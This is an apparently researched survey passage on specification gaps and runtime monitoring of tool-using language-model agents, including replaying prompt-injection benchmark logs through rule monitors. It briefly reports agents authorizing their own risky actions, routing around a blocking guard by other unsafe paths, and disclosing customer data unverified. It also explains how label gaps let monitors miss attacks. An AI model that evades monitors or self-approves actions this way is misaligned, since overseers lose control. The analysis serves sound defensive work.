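Hoskote and colleagues' score is the share of states in which at least one flip matters. For $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$, the score is 2 of 4, with or without $*$ in the vocabulary. Adding $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$ raises it to 4 of 4. Six flips are still uncovered at that perfect score, and the score doesn't measure effects outside the vocabulary, such as a spilled drink.

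Flipping propositions can thus find an omitted effect only if the specification's vocabulary can express it. Chockler and colleagues' version for circuits is a partial exception, because it also flips internal signals that the specification can't mention. Flipping such a signal in a state redirects every transition into that state to the state that differs only in that signal. If a model of the office stored "decoration broken" as an internal variable with no label, this check would list the variable as uncovered. It would also list any bookkeeping variable that doesn't affect whether the model satisfies the specification, and it can't flip a variable that the model doesn't contain.

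### The cost of checking every flip

The obvious algorithm runs the model checker once for every flip. For CTL, a temporal logic that describes what holds on all or some of the possible continuations of a run, one check takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. Repeating the check for every state makes the total time roughly quadratic in the model's size. The office, with 108 cells and eight propositions, would need 864 checks, which is easy. A circuit with 30 bits of memory can have over a billion states, and each signal would need a check for every state.

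Hoskote and colleagues' own algorithm takes about as long as ordinary model checking, but it accepts only some CTL formulas. According to Chockler and colleagues, it also computes a slightly different set of states, which can depend on the formula's syntax. For the formula "$q$ or not $q$", it marks every state where $q$ is true as covered, although flipping $q$ could not make the formula false.

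Chockler and colleagues offer two alternatives for full CTL. One handles all the flips of a proposition together. For each part of the formula, it computes the set of pairs $(w, v)$ such that the part is true at state $w$ when the proposition is flipped at state $v$. Pairs of states need twice as many Boolean variables as single states, which can make the computation much larger.

The other alternative repeatedly divides the states in half. It leaves the proposition's value unknown in one half and tests whether the known values already guarantee the specification. If they do, no flip in that half can change the result, so those states don't need separate tests. Otherwise, the algorithm splits that half again and reuses the work already done. For $o$ in the coffee model, the formula holds whatever the values at $s_0$ and $s_1$, so both are uncovered. When the values at $s_2$ and $s_3$ are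 unknown, the result is undetermined, and splitting the pair shows that only a flip at $s_3$ changes it. On average over random assignments of the proposition, the running time is proportional to the time for one model check multiplied by the logarithm of the number of states.

These methods don't carry over to LTL. In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues call the obvious algorithm "useless for practical applications" and reduce the problem to ordinary model checking with two extra Boolean variables, which at most quadruple the number of states. One variable may become true at any step, and the other ensures that the flip happens only once. The model checker then searches for a run in which a single flip violates the formula.

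This version flips a value on only one visit to a state, not on every visit, which can change the count. In the coffee model, $s_3$ repeats forever. If $o$ is false on one of those visits, the agent is still at the office on the next, so $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$ holds, and only one of the 12 flips breaks it. With $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$, the total is five. Chockler and colleagues show that neither kind of flip always covers more than the other, and define a third kind, which can flip the value on any selection of visits.

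### Long lists of harmless flips

Even with a fast algorithm, the designer still has to read the results. Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman report in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* that users typically get an overwhelming number of uncovered changes, many of them false alarms, and may start to ignore the results. They consider this one reason industrial tools have been slow to include coverage checks.

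Their example is the property "every request is eventually granted" in a chip that keeps the grant signal on for several cycles. Switching the signal off in any one cycle leaves it on in the others, so the property still holds and the check reports every cycle as uncovered. They propose "stuttering coverage", which flips a signal for a whole stretch in which its value doesn't change. Switching the grant off for the entire stretch violates the property, so those false alarms disappear. In the coffee model with $\mathsf{G}\,\neg *$, the six uncovered flips become three stretches: $c$ at $s_0$, $c$ from $s_2$ onwards, and $o$ from $s_0$ to $s_2$.

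Ben-David and colleagues assume that designers change a signal only for a reason, so the moment of change deserves the most attention. They note that chip designers avoid unnecessary changes to save power. The assumption is less convincing for a robot's labels, which change whenever the robot crosses a marked cell.

### Comparison with the most permissive model

Katz, Grumberg and Geist proposed a different method in 1999. They build a model with every behaviour the specification allows and no others. They then compare it with the real system and list the initial states, states and transitions that the model has but the system doesn't. In one test, they removed a condition from the specification of a circuit that grants access to one of two users. The comparison showed a state in which both users had access at once.

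The method handles only safety properties, which a finite stretch of a run can violate, so it can't handle "eventually" as it stands. Suppose the specification only requires that the agent not enter the office before it has the coffee. The permissive model contains states labelled $\{*\}$, and a model of the careful agent has none. Comparing the two shows the designer that nothing forbids breaking decorations. But it also shows that the agent could have visited A, B, C or D. To remove every difference, the designer would have to write a specification that allows only what the agent already does.

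Chockler and colleagues reject the method as too strict because they want specifications to be "much more abstract than their implementations". A coffee specification, for example, should accept any sensible route. They concede that their own measure partly shares the problem, because it isn't clear that specifications should aim for high coverage.

Katz, Grumberg and Geist's comparison also detects when several states of the system correspond to one state of the permissive model. If the system has a hidden "decoration broken" variable, the agent can be at the office in two states with the same label, and both may correspond to the same permissive state. The comparison can therefore detect a difference that no formula over the vocabulary can express. The designer still has to work out whether that difference matters or is just redundancy in the system.

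### Conditions that have no effect

A specification can also contain a condition that never applies. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of a system that receives no requests. Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. To detect it, a tool replaces part of the formula with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then checks the model again. If the changed formula still holds, the original part did not affect the result.

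The earlier formula $\mathsf{G}((c \wedge o) \rightarrow \neg *)$ fails this test in the office, where no cell has both marks. Replacing $\neg *$ with "false" gives a stricter formula that forbids such cells and also holds. A coverage check would give the same warning, because flipping $*$ alone could not break the formula.

A specification can pass the vacuity test and still be incomplete. In $\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o)$, replacing either $c$ or $o$ with "false" makes the formula false, so both parts matter. But the formula doesn't constrain decorations, and vacuity checking doesn't detect this because it tests only what the designer has written.

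### Mutating the program

Flipping a label is a special case of mutation testing, which makes small changes to a system and counts how many a test or specification detects. Recent work applies mutation testing to Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves a method's code satisfies its formal specification. These specifications describe a method's inputs and outputs rather than traces, but they can be incomplete in the same way.

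*MutDafny* (2025) found that specifications rejected 82% of mutated programs on average. A mutated program that passes doesn't always expose a gap in the specification, because some changes to the code don't affect its behavior. Of 284 passing programs that the researchers examined by hand, 77 pointed to a weak specification and 157 behaved exactly like the original program. They couldn't classify the other 50.

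*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by requiring evidence. It defines a specification as weak if two programs satisfy it but give different outputs for the same valid input. The proof is a second program, a mutant of the original, and an input on which their outputs differ. One method in the dataset computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The verifier therefore accepts a mutant that always returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

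A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. To check for this, their tool calls the method twice on the same input and has the verifier try to prove that the results are equal. The verifier can use only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the output.

Silva and colleagues obtained a certificate of one kind or the other for all 3,910 methods in their dataset, 91.3% of them automatically. They certified 3,323 specifications as weak, but this doesn't show how often weak specifications occur naturally, because most of the dataset comes from a benchmark whose creators asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. More informatively, 70.2% of the supposedly strong specifications in the benchmark's single-method files were weak. Human labels were more reliable, but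 among 218 methods from another benchmark, 19 specifications that people had labelled strong were weak.

A weak specification isn't always a mistake. By this definition, any coffee specification that allows two routes is weak if the output includes the route. A strong specification may also determine the wrong output. The comparison's own vocabulary covers only returned values and the memory that a method may modify, so two programs that differ only in running time count as the same.

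### Mutation tests of temporal assertions

Most of the recent evidence on temporal specifications comes from hardware, where engineers write assertions about how a chip's signals should change over time. Language models can now draft these assertions from the design documents. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) concludes that mutation analysis reliably measures the completeness of model-written program specifications, though its sample was small. Human annotators judged 12 of the 20 specifications incomplete.

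*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 83 hardware designs. Each design had 20 buggy versions, each with one injected bug. A bug counted as detected if it violated at least one of the model's assertions that was provably true of the correct design. The models detected between 5.1% and 11.7% of the bugs per attempt. Merging the assertions from three attempts raised the best result to 18.5%.

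The same assertions scored much better on simpler measures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest detection rate in a single attempt, 65.7% of the design was structurally connected to the assertions, but the proofs needed only 23.3%. An assertion that mentions a signal may constrain very little of the logic behind it. Wu and colleagues placed the bugs in logic connected to signals that the documents describe, so the low detection rates mostly reflect what the assertions omit and don't measure what the documents leave out. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

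Feeding undetected mutations back to the model can help. *AssertCoder* (2025) removes assertions that detect nothing and gives the model the location and logs of each missed mutation so that it can write better ones. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) also has a mutation step and reports "effective" detection rates of 90–100% on six of seven designs. On the seventh, a memory controller, some timing changes caused no visible failure within the number of steps the tool could search. These results aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' result because the designs and counting methods differ.

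*SpecRL* (2026) uses a similar score as a reward for training a model to write specifications. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs for a program, and the score is the share of them that a specification rejects. This rewards stricter specifications, but the score doesn't cover wrong outputs that were never proposed, so it can have the same kind of gap as the specifications it measures.

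### Comparing runs with equal labels

None of these tests directly answers the question that inexpressible effects raise, which is what can differ between two runs with the same label trace. The earlier search with two copies of the environment can prove that a particular effect is inexpressible, but someone has to name the effect first. To discover effects that nobody has named, a designer can compare the raw runs:

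1. Record runs from several different policies, with the full state at every step.
2. Compute the label traces and group together the runs whose traces are equal.
3. Within each group, list the state variables whose values differ.
4. Ask a person which of the differences matter.
5. For each one that does, add a proposition and a way to detect it, then label the runs again and repeat.

In the office grid, the agent picks up the coffee at (3, 6) and needs three more moves to reach the office at (4, 4). Without $*$ in the vocabulary, and assuming that (3, 4) has no mark or wall, three three-move routes have the same label trace.

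| Moves after the coffee | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Decoration at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, down, down | (4, 6) | (4, 5) | (4, 4) | Intact |
| Down, right, down | (3, 5) | (4, 5) | (4, 4) | Broken |
| Down, down, right | (3, 5) | (3, 4) | (4, 4) | Broken |

The comparison lists the positions at steps 2 and 3 and the condition of the decoration. A person would probably ignore the positions and notice the decoration. In a larger environment the list could be very long, so it would help to first show the differences that last until the end of the run. This ordering gives low priority to temporary harms, such as blocking a fire exit for a minute.

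The search needs varied runs. If they all come from one trained agent that always takes the shortcut through (3, 5), every run has the same effect on the decoration, and comparing them reveals nothing. Including deliveries by a careful person would reveal the difference. Long runs also rarely have the same label trace by chance, so the designer may need to create matching pairs, for example by changing a few actions in a recorded run and keeping the result if its label trace stays the same.

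The same method can find omissions. Before grouping the runs, the designer deletes from the labels every proposition that the specification doesn't use. If $*$ is in the vocabulary but no rule mentions it, the careful and careless runs fall into the same group. Restoring the full labels shows that they differ in $*$, so adding a rule about $*$ is enough to fix the omission.

A person can judge only the differences that the simulator or log records. If the state contains only the agent's position, the table loses its last column. Someone who knows that a decoration stood at (3, 5) could still infer the damage from the route, but anyone else would see three harmless routes to the office.

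## What the logs of language-model agents record

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. Its raw run is everything those calls do, including their effects on other computers and people. Nobody records all of this, so a monitor has only a log of the messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results the tools returned. A program converts the log into labels, and the monitor applies its rules to them.

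Suppose an agent deletes a shared file that was a colleague's only copy. Information about this effect can disappear in three places:

- The log may contain the call and the reply "done", but nothing about other copies.
- The program that classifies calls may label this one "destructive action" and drop the file's name, or it may give the call no label at all.
- The labels may include "destructive action" although no rule places a condition on it.

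If the log or the classification loses the information about an effect, the effect cannot be expressed using the labels. If the labels retain that information but the rules don't use it, the specification omits the effect. When the log still contains information missing from the labels, a designer can relabel old runs. Otherwise, only new runs with better logging will help.

### Replaying recorded runs through a monitor

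Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined how much of this information existing logs contain. Their study is separate from the one on medical evacuations, but it uses the same monitor, MonPoly. They took runs that three benchmarks had already published and replayed them through the monitor:

- AgentDojo tests attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The main results come from 6,899 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o without any defence. After excluding 96 runs with no tool calls, the researchers had 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 without.
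- STAC contains 483 recorded attacks. Each is a chain of calls that look harmless individually and end in a harmful one.
- R-Judge contains 571 agent records, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 labelled safe.

The study tested five general rules of the same form: a risky action must have an approval somewhere before it. The risky classes are destroying data, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data outside, and changing a device or its settings. The rule for destructive actions is

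$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall a\,\big(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big),$$

where $\mathsf{O}$ ("once") means that something is true now or was true at an earlier step. In the STAC logs, $a$ identifies the whole chain, so any earlier approval in the same chain counts.

A program assigned the classes by searching for words in each tool's name. "Delete" and "purge" indicate a destructive action, "transfer" a financial one, and "confirm" and "approve" an approval. In STAC's chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The search and the read get no label, so the label trace is an approval followed by a destructive action, which satisfies the rule.

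That approval came from a call the agent itself made. If the agent called the confirmation tool without asking anyone, the label trace would be the same. The evacuation agent that authorized itself exploited a similar gap, although its log recorded who had acted.

Dropping the unlabelled calls is safe for these five rules because "once" depends only on whether an approval came earlier, not on how many steps earlier.

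No agent ran during the study, so the results show when a rule would have fired but not how the agent would have responded to a refusal, which could make a large difference. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, describe an experiment in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They caution that this finding rests on a single study.

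### What the five rules detected

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the benchmark |
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ is always false. The rule for destructive actions then reduces to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{destructive}$, and the other four rules reduce in the same way, so the monitor flags every call in a risky class. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would produce the same verdicts.

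In AgentDojo's banking tasks, both attackers and ordinary customers move money, and the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or outgoing messages, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Results also varied with the model. Across 22 sets of undefended runs, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

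In 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. The user's legitimate task may have triggered some of those early warnings, because the same rules also fire on harmless runs.

Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formula correctly. The agreement doesn't test the labels, because all four programs read the same label traces and would agree no matter what the classification had left out.

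Kekatos and colleagues describe the 136 chains that the monitor missed as ending in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar or adding text to an existing document. At least one of them, chain 395, ends in a deletion, which is one of the five classes. Their exported STAC log has 357 labelled events, and 347 of them triggered the rule, so at most ten of the missed chains can end in a labelled action. The other 126 or more must end in an action with no label.

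### What the classification discards

The log contains the tool's name and arguments for those 126 or more chains, but the classification produces no labels from them. A chain that ends by changing a calendar can have the same empty label trace as one that ends by reading it, so no rule over the five classes can treat them differently. A designer could add a class for calendar changes and relabel the recorded chains.

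The classification also gives some different actions the same label. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In the other, it pays an attacker whose account number appears only in the text of an email. Both transfers are labelled "financial", so both runs get the same verdict.

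The log includes the payee, so the researchers wrote a finer rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not already appeared in a sender or recipient field. They wrote a similar rule for email recipients in AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

| Rule, applied alone | Successful attacks flagged (%) | Harmless runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2 | 44.0 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0 | 24.0 |
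| Any outgoing data without approval | 42.5 | 15.2 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2 | 10.9 |

These rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless workspace runs. Pooling the harmless runs of all the published models gives stronger evidence. The payee rule cleared 75 of 700 banking runs that the general rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 workspace runs. Neither rule could flag any additional runs, because each only adds a condition to the general rule.

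Arguments such as an account number are easy to extract, but the meaning of a message is not. About 29% of STAC cases are harmful because of what a text says, or because the agent wrongly trusts or filters a tool's results. Good and dangerous medical advice can be sent through the same messaging tool and get the same label. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low detection rate on R-Judge to this problem, since most of its unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, likewise excludes policies about what an agent may say.

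### Errors in the classification

The labels are coarse and sometimes wrong. To measure the errors, the researchers classified 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. The keyword program gave exactly the right class for 47 of them (87.0%). Of the classes it assigned, 90% were correct, and it assigned 84% of those it should have. It recognized all seven destructive tools but only four of the six that send data outside.

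An early version of the program treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, even within "Slack", the name of a messaging service. It therefore counted 595 calls to tools that invite or remove Slack users as approvals, and each one disabled all five rules for the rest of its run. Fixing this and a similar confusion about read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

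The remaining choices in the classification also affect the results. Across four ways of assigning the classes, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The settings with the highest detection also flagged the most harmless runs.

The Slack error also exposes an omission in the rules, which let one approval permit every later risky action in the run. The rules accept both an approval followed by one deletion and an approval followed by a hundred, even though their label traces differ. A designer could require a fresh approval before each risky action without changing the labels. Requiring approval for the particular file would mean changing them, because the label for an approval doesn't include what the user approved.

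### Approvals that could not occur

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and better logging would not have recorded any. An approval responds to a proposed action, so it requires a later message from the user, but in each run the user sends only one message, at the start. None of AgentDojo's 68 tools requests approval either.

These approvals differ from both kinds of gap. No possible run contains an approval, so two runs with the same label trace can't differ in one. A new rule wouldn't help either, because requiring approval for an action bans the action if approval can never come. To fix this, the benchmark's designers would have to give the user a turn after the agent proposes an action.

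STAC allows several user messages per chain, 2.61 on average. A search of tool names finds approvals in only six chains (1.2%). A strict search of the users' words finds permission in 39 (8.1%), so classifying by tool name misses most of the approvals in the log. However, only three chains (0.6%) have an approval before the harmful call, because the attacks work by reaching that call without going back to the user.

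As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing a record, and its runs average 7.08 user messages. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the change. The share ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across combinations of model and task type.

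None of tau-bench's 26 tools is for approvals, so a classification based on tool names would miss these 1,039 approvals. They are in the log, though, and a program that read the user's messages could label them. The researchers couldn't measure detection on tau-bench because its runs aren't labelled for attacks.

### What the logs never contained

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the order of calls but not their times. They also lack structured records of the state before and after a call, and don't mark which actions are reversible. The recipient of a payment or message is available in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC chains and 5.8% of R-Judge records.

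One rule in the study allows a data export only if the user gave consent within the past 24 hours. None of the three benchmarks' logs include times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test the rule. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one 48 hours after. Without times, both cases appear as consent followed by export, and reclassifying the events in the benchmark logs cannot separate them.

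The researchers added fields to the log of AgentDojo's banking runs one group at a time to find out what each type of information contributes.

| Information in the log | Rule that becomes possible | Successful attacks flagged (%) | Harmless runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of action | No transfer without approval | 79.2 | 44.0 |
| Also the recipient | No transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0 | 24.0 |
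| Also where each piece of information came from | The same, with a check on the source | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Also an identifier for each approval | Approval for this particular action | Not testable: no approvals in 1,545 runs | Not testable |
| Also times and states | Time limits and conditions on the state | Not testable: no timestamps | Not testable |

The check on the source made no difference to these rates because it protects only against someone tampering with the log.

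Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event have twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. They argue that recording these adds little overhead because the software that runs the agent already has them when it makes a call. The actor field would show that the agent made the confirmation call in chain 395. The two state fields could reveal an edited spam rule even if nobody had created a class for such edits.

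The new fields would still leave gaps. The approval field would stay empty in AgentDojo, as the researchers point out. The state fields can cover only what the software can read, so they wouldn't show that a deleted file was a colleague's only copy if the software had no access to that colleague's computer. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system for checking tool calls, notes that permission for an action may depend on what the user has been shown, but none of the twelve fields records this.

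The following table sorts the study's findings by the test for inexpressible and omitted effects.

| Difference between runs | Where the information disappears | Kind of gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a calendar or reading it | Classification | Inexpressible over the labels | A new class and a rule; old logs are enough |
| Paying a supplier or an attacker | Classification | Inexpressible over the labels | Read the payee from the logged call |
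| Sending good or dangerous advice | Classification | Inexpressible over the labels | A proposition about the content of the text |
| Recent or outdated consent | Log | Inexpressible | Timestamps in new logs |
| One deletion or a hundred after an approval | Rules | Omitted | A stricter rule |
| An approval in AgentDojo | It can't occur | Neither | A turn for the user to respond |

### Calls that no rule mentions

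A specification that refers to tools by name avoids the loss from classifying calls, because every call has its own label, but it can still omit calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed call before the tool runs. If the call would violate the specification, the model has to generate a different one.

One of their rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify the customer by calling `find_user_id_by_email` before it calls `get_order_details`. In general, the requirement "before calling $P$, call $P'$" becomes

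$$\forall t\,\Big(\big(T_t = P \wedge \varphi_1\big) \rightarrow \exists t'\,\big(t' < t \wedge T_{t'} = P' \wedge \varphi_2\big)\Big),$$

where $T_t$ is the tool that the agent calls at step $t$. The conditions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ can refer to details such as the order number.

If we add a call to a tool $Q$ that the specification doesn't mention, $T_t = P$ is false at that step, so the requirement is automatically true there. The call to $Q$ also can't serve as the required call to $P'$. The same reasoning applies to Agent-C's other temporal rules, because each applies only to calls to named tools. The new call therefore doesn't affect whether the log complies, and Agent-C allows it. Kamath and colleagues' correctness proof relies on this for one tool, `emit_error`, which records error messages and never appears in a specification.

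This is harmless for error messages. But consider an invented example in which the shop later installs a tool that exports every customer's orders, and nobody updates the specification. The agent could call the tool without identifying anyone. The log would contain the tool's name, so the effect would be missing from the specification, and one new rule would fix that.

On tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. The compliance figures measure adherence to rules the researchers wrote. In 34 additional tasks with a malicious user, Agent-C allowed no harm, but a run counted as harmful only if the agent made the calls on a handwritten list for that task. Neither measure would count damage done through a tool that nobody had thought to list, though this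 matters less in a benchmark with a small, fixed set of tools.

Agent-C extends its vocabulary beyond the log by letting developers supply functions that read the tools' stored data. One such function checks whether a proposed refund would go to the original payment method, even if that method never appeared in the conversation. The specification can use a fact from the stored data only if someone has written a function for it.

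Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, include a rule with the opposite default. Their system checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. With $A$ for the set of approved tools, the rule is

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\neg\bigvee_{u\,\notin\,A} \mathit{call}_u,$$

which forbids calls to any tool outside $A$ on every path through the plan. This is a "nothing else" clause over tool names. It would block the new export tool until someone approved it, and it would block harmless new tools as well. In four test cases, rules of this kind accepted a correct plan and rejected a faulty one, although the researchers had written all the plans by hand. The rule also can't constrain what an approved tool does, because the system treats each tool call as a black box.

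### Learned events and propositions from messages

A designer doesn't have to choose the propositions by hand. RM-VLM uses a language model to write them from descriptions of tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, learn them from recorded runs and their outcomes in these steps:

1. A language model proposes a program that extracts fields from each step of a log, such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. The researchers then fix this program, so no language model runs during monitoring.
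2. The system converts each step into a list of word frequencies.
3. A trained function assigns the step to one of a limited number of event symbols. It learns to do this together with a neural network that predicts whether the run will fail.
4. A separate procedure builds a finite automaton over the event symbols by merging histories with a similar risk of failure.

The symbols have no predefined meaning, and different actions can share one. Training favors giving two actions different symbols when this helps predict failure. It does not favor a separate symbol for an effect unrelated to the benchmark's verdict, such as a broken decoration when the task is only to deliver coffee.

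Huang and colleagues compared their system, which uses symbols, with a version that received the word frequencies directly. On a 100-point scale for how well the predictions rank failing runs above successful ones, the direct version scored between 0.4 and 2.4 points higher across four benchmarks. The small difference suggests that the symbols preserve most of the information that predicts failure, but it doesn't measure how much other information they preserve.

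*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) describes TemporalGuard, which monitors conversations by translating messages into atomic propositions and checking them with a version of LTL that refers to the past. It can cover what an agent says, which a monitor of tool calls alone can't. The translation is a labelling function, so it can assign the same propositions to messages that differ in meaning.

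### Comparing whole databases

Some benchmarks check the stored data instead of the calls. Tau-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the expected state. AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, tests its databases for both required and unexpected changes.

Comparing the database with its expected contents enlarges the vocabulary to every stored field. Suppose a customer asks to return a camera, and the agent processes the return but also changes the customer's address. The comparison detects the change without a rule about addresses, because the address field no longer has its expected value. This is a practical version of the earlier proposal to check every variable in a simulator's state. It works well in a benchmark, where the database is complete and nobody else is changing it.

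A comparison of final states can miss what an agent did along the way, including the order of its steps. If an agent changes a record and then restores it, the final database is the same as if it had done nothing. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) make the same objection to evaluating agents by their final answers. Huang and colleagues checked five rules about tool use on 359 recorded retail runs from a successor to tau-bench. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule.

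A specification that refers only to a database's fields can't express effects outside the database, however many fields there are. In one tau-bench task that Kamath and colleagues describe, a customer wants to return a camera. An agent with a different guardrail looked up the order and disclosed its details without first checking who the customer was. Looking up an order doesn't change any stored record, so if the agent had stopped there, the database would have been the same as if it had refused.
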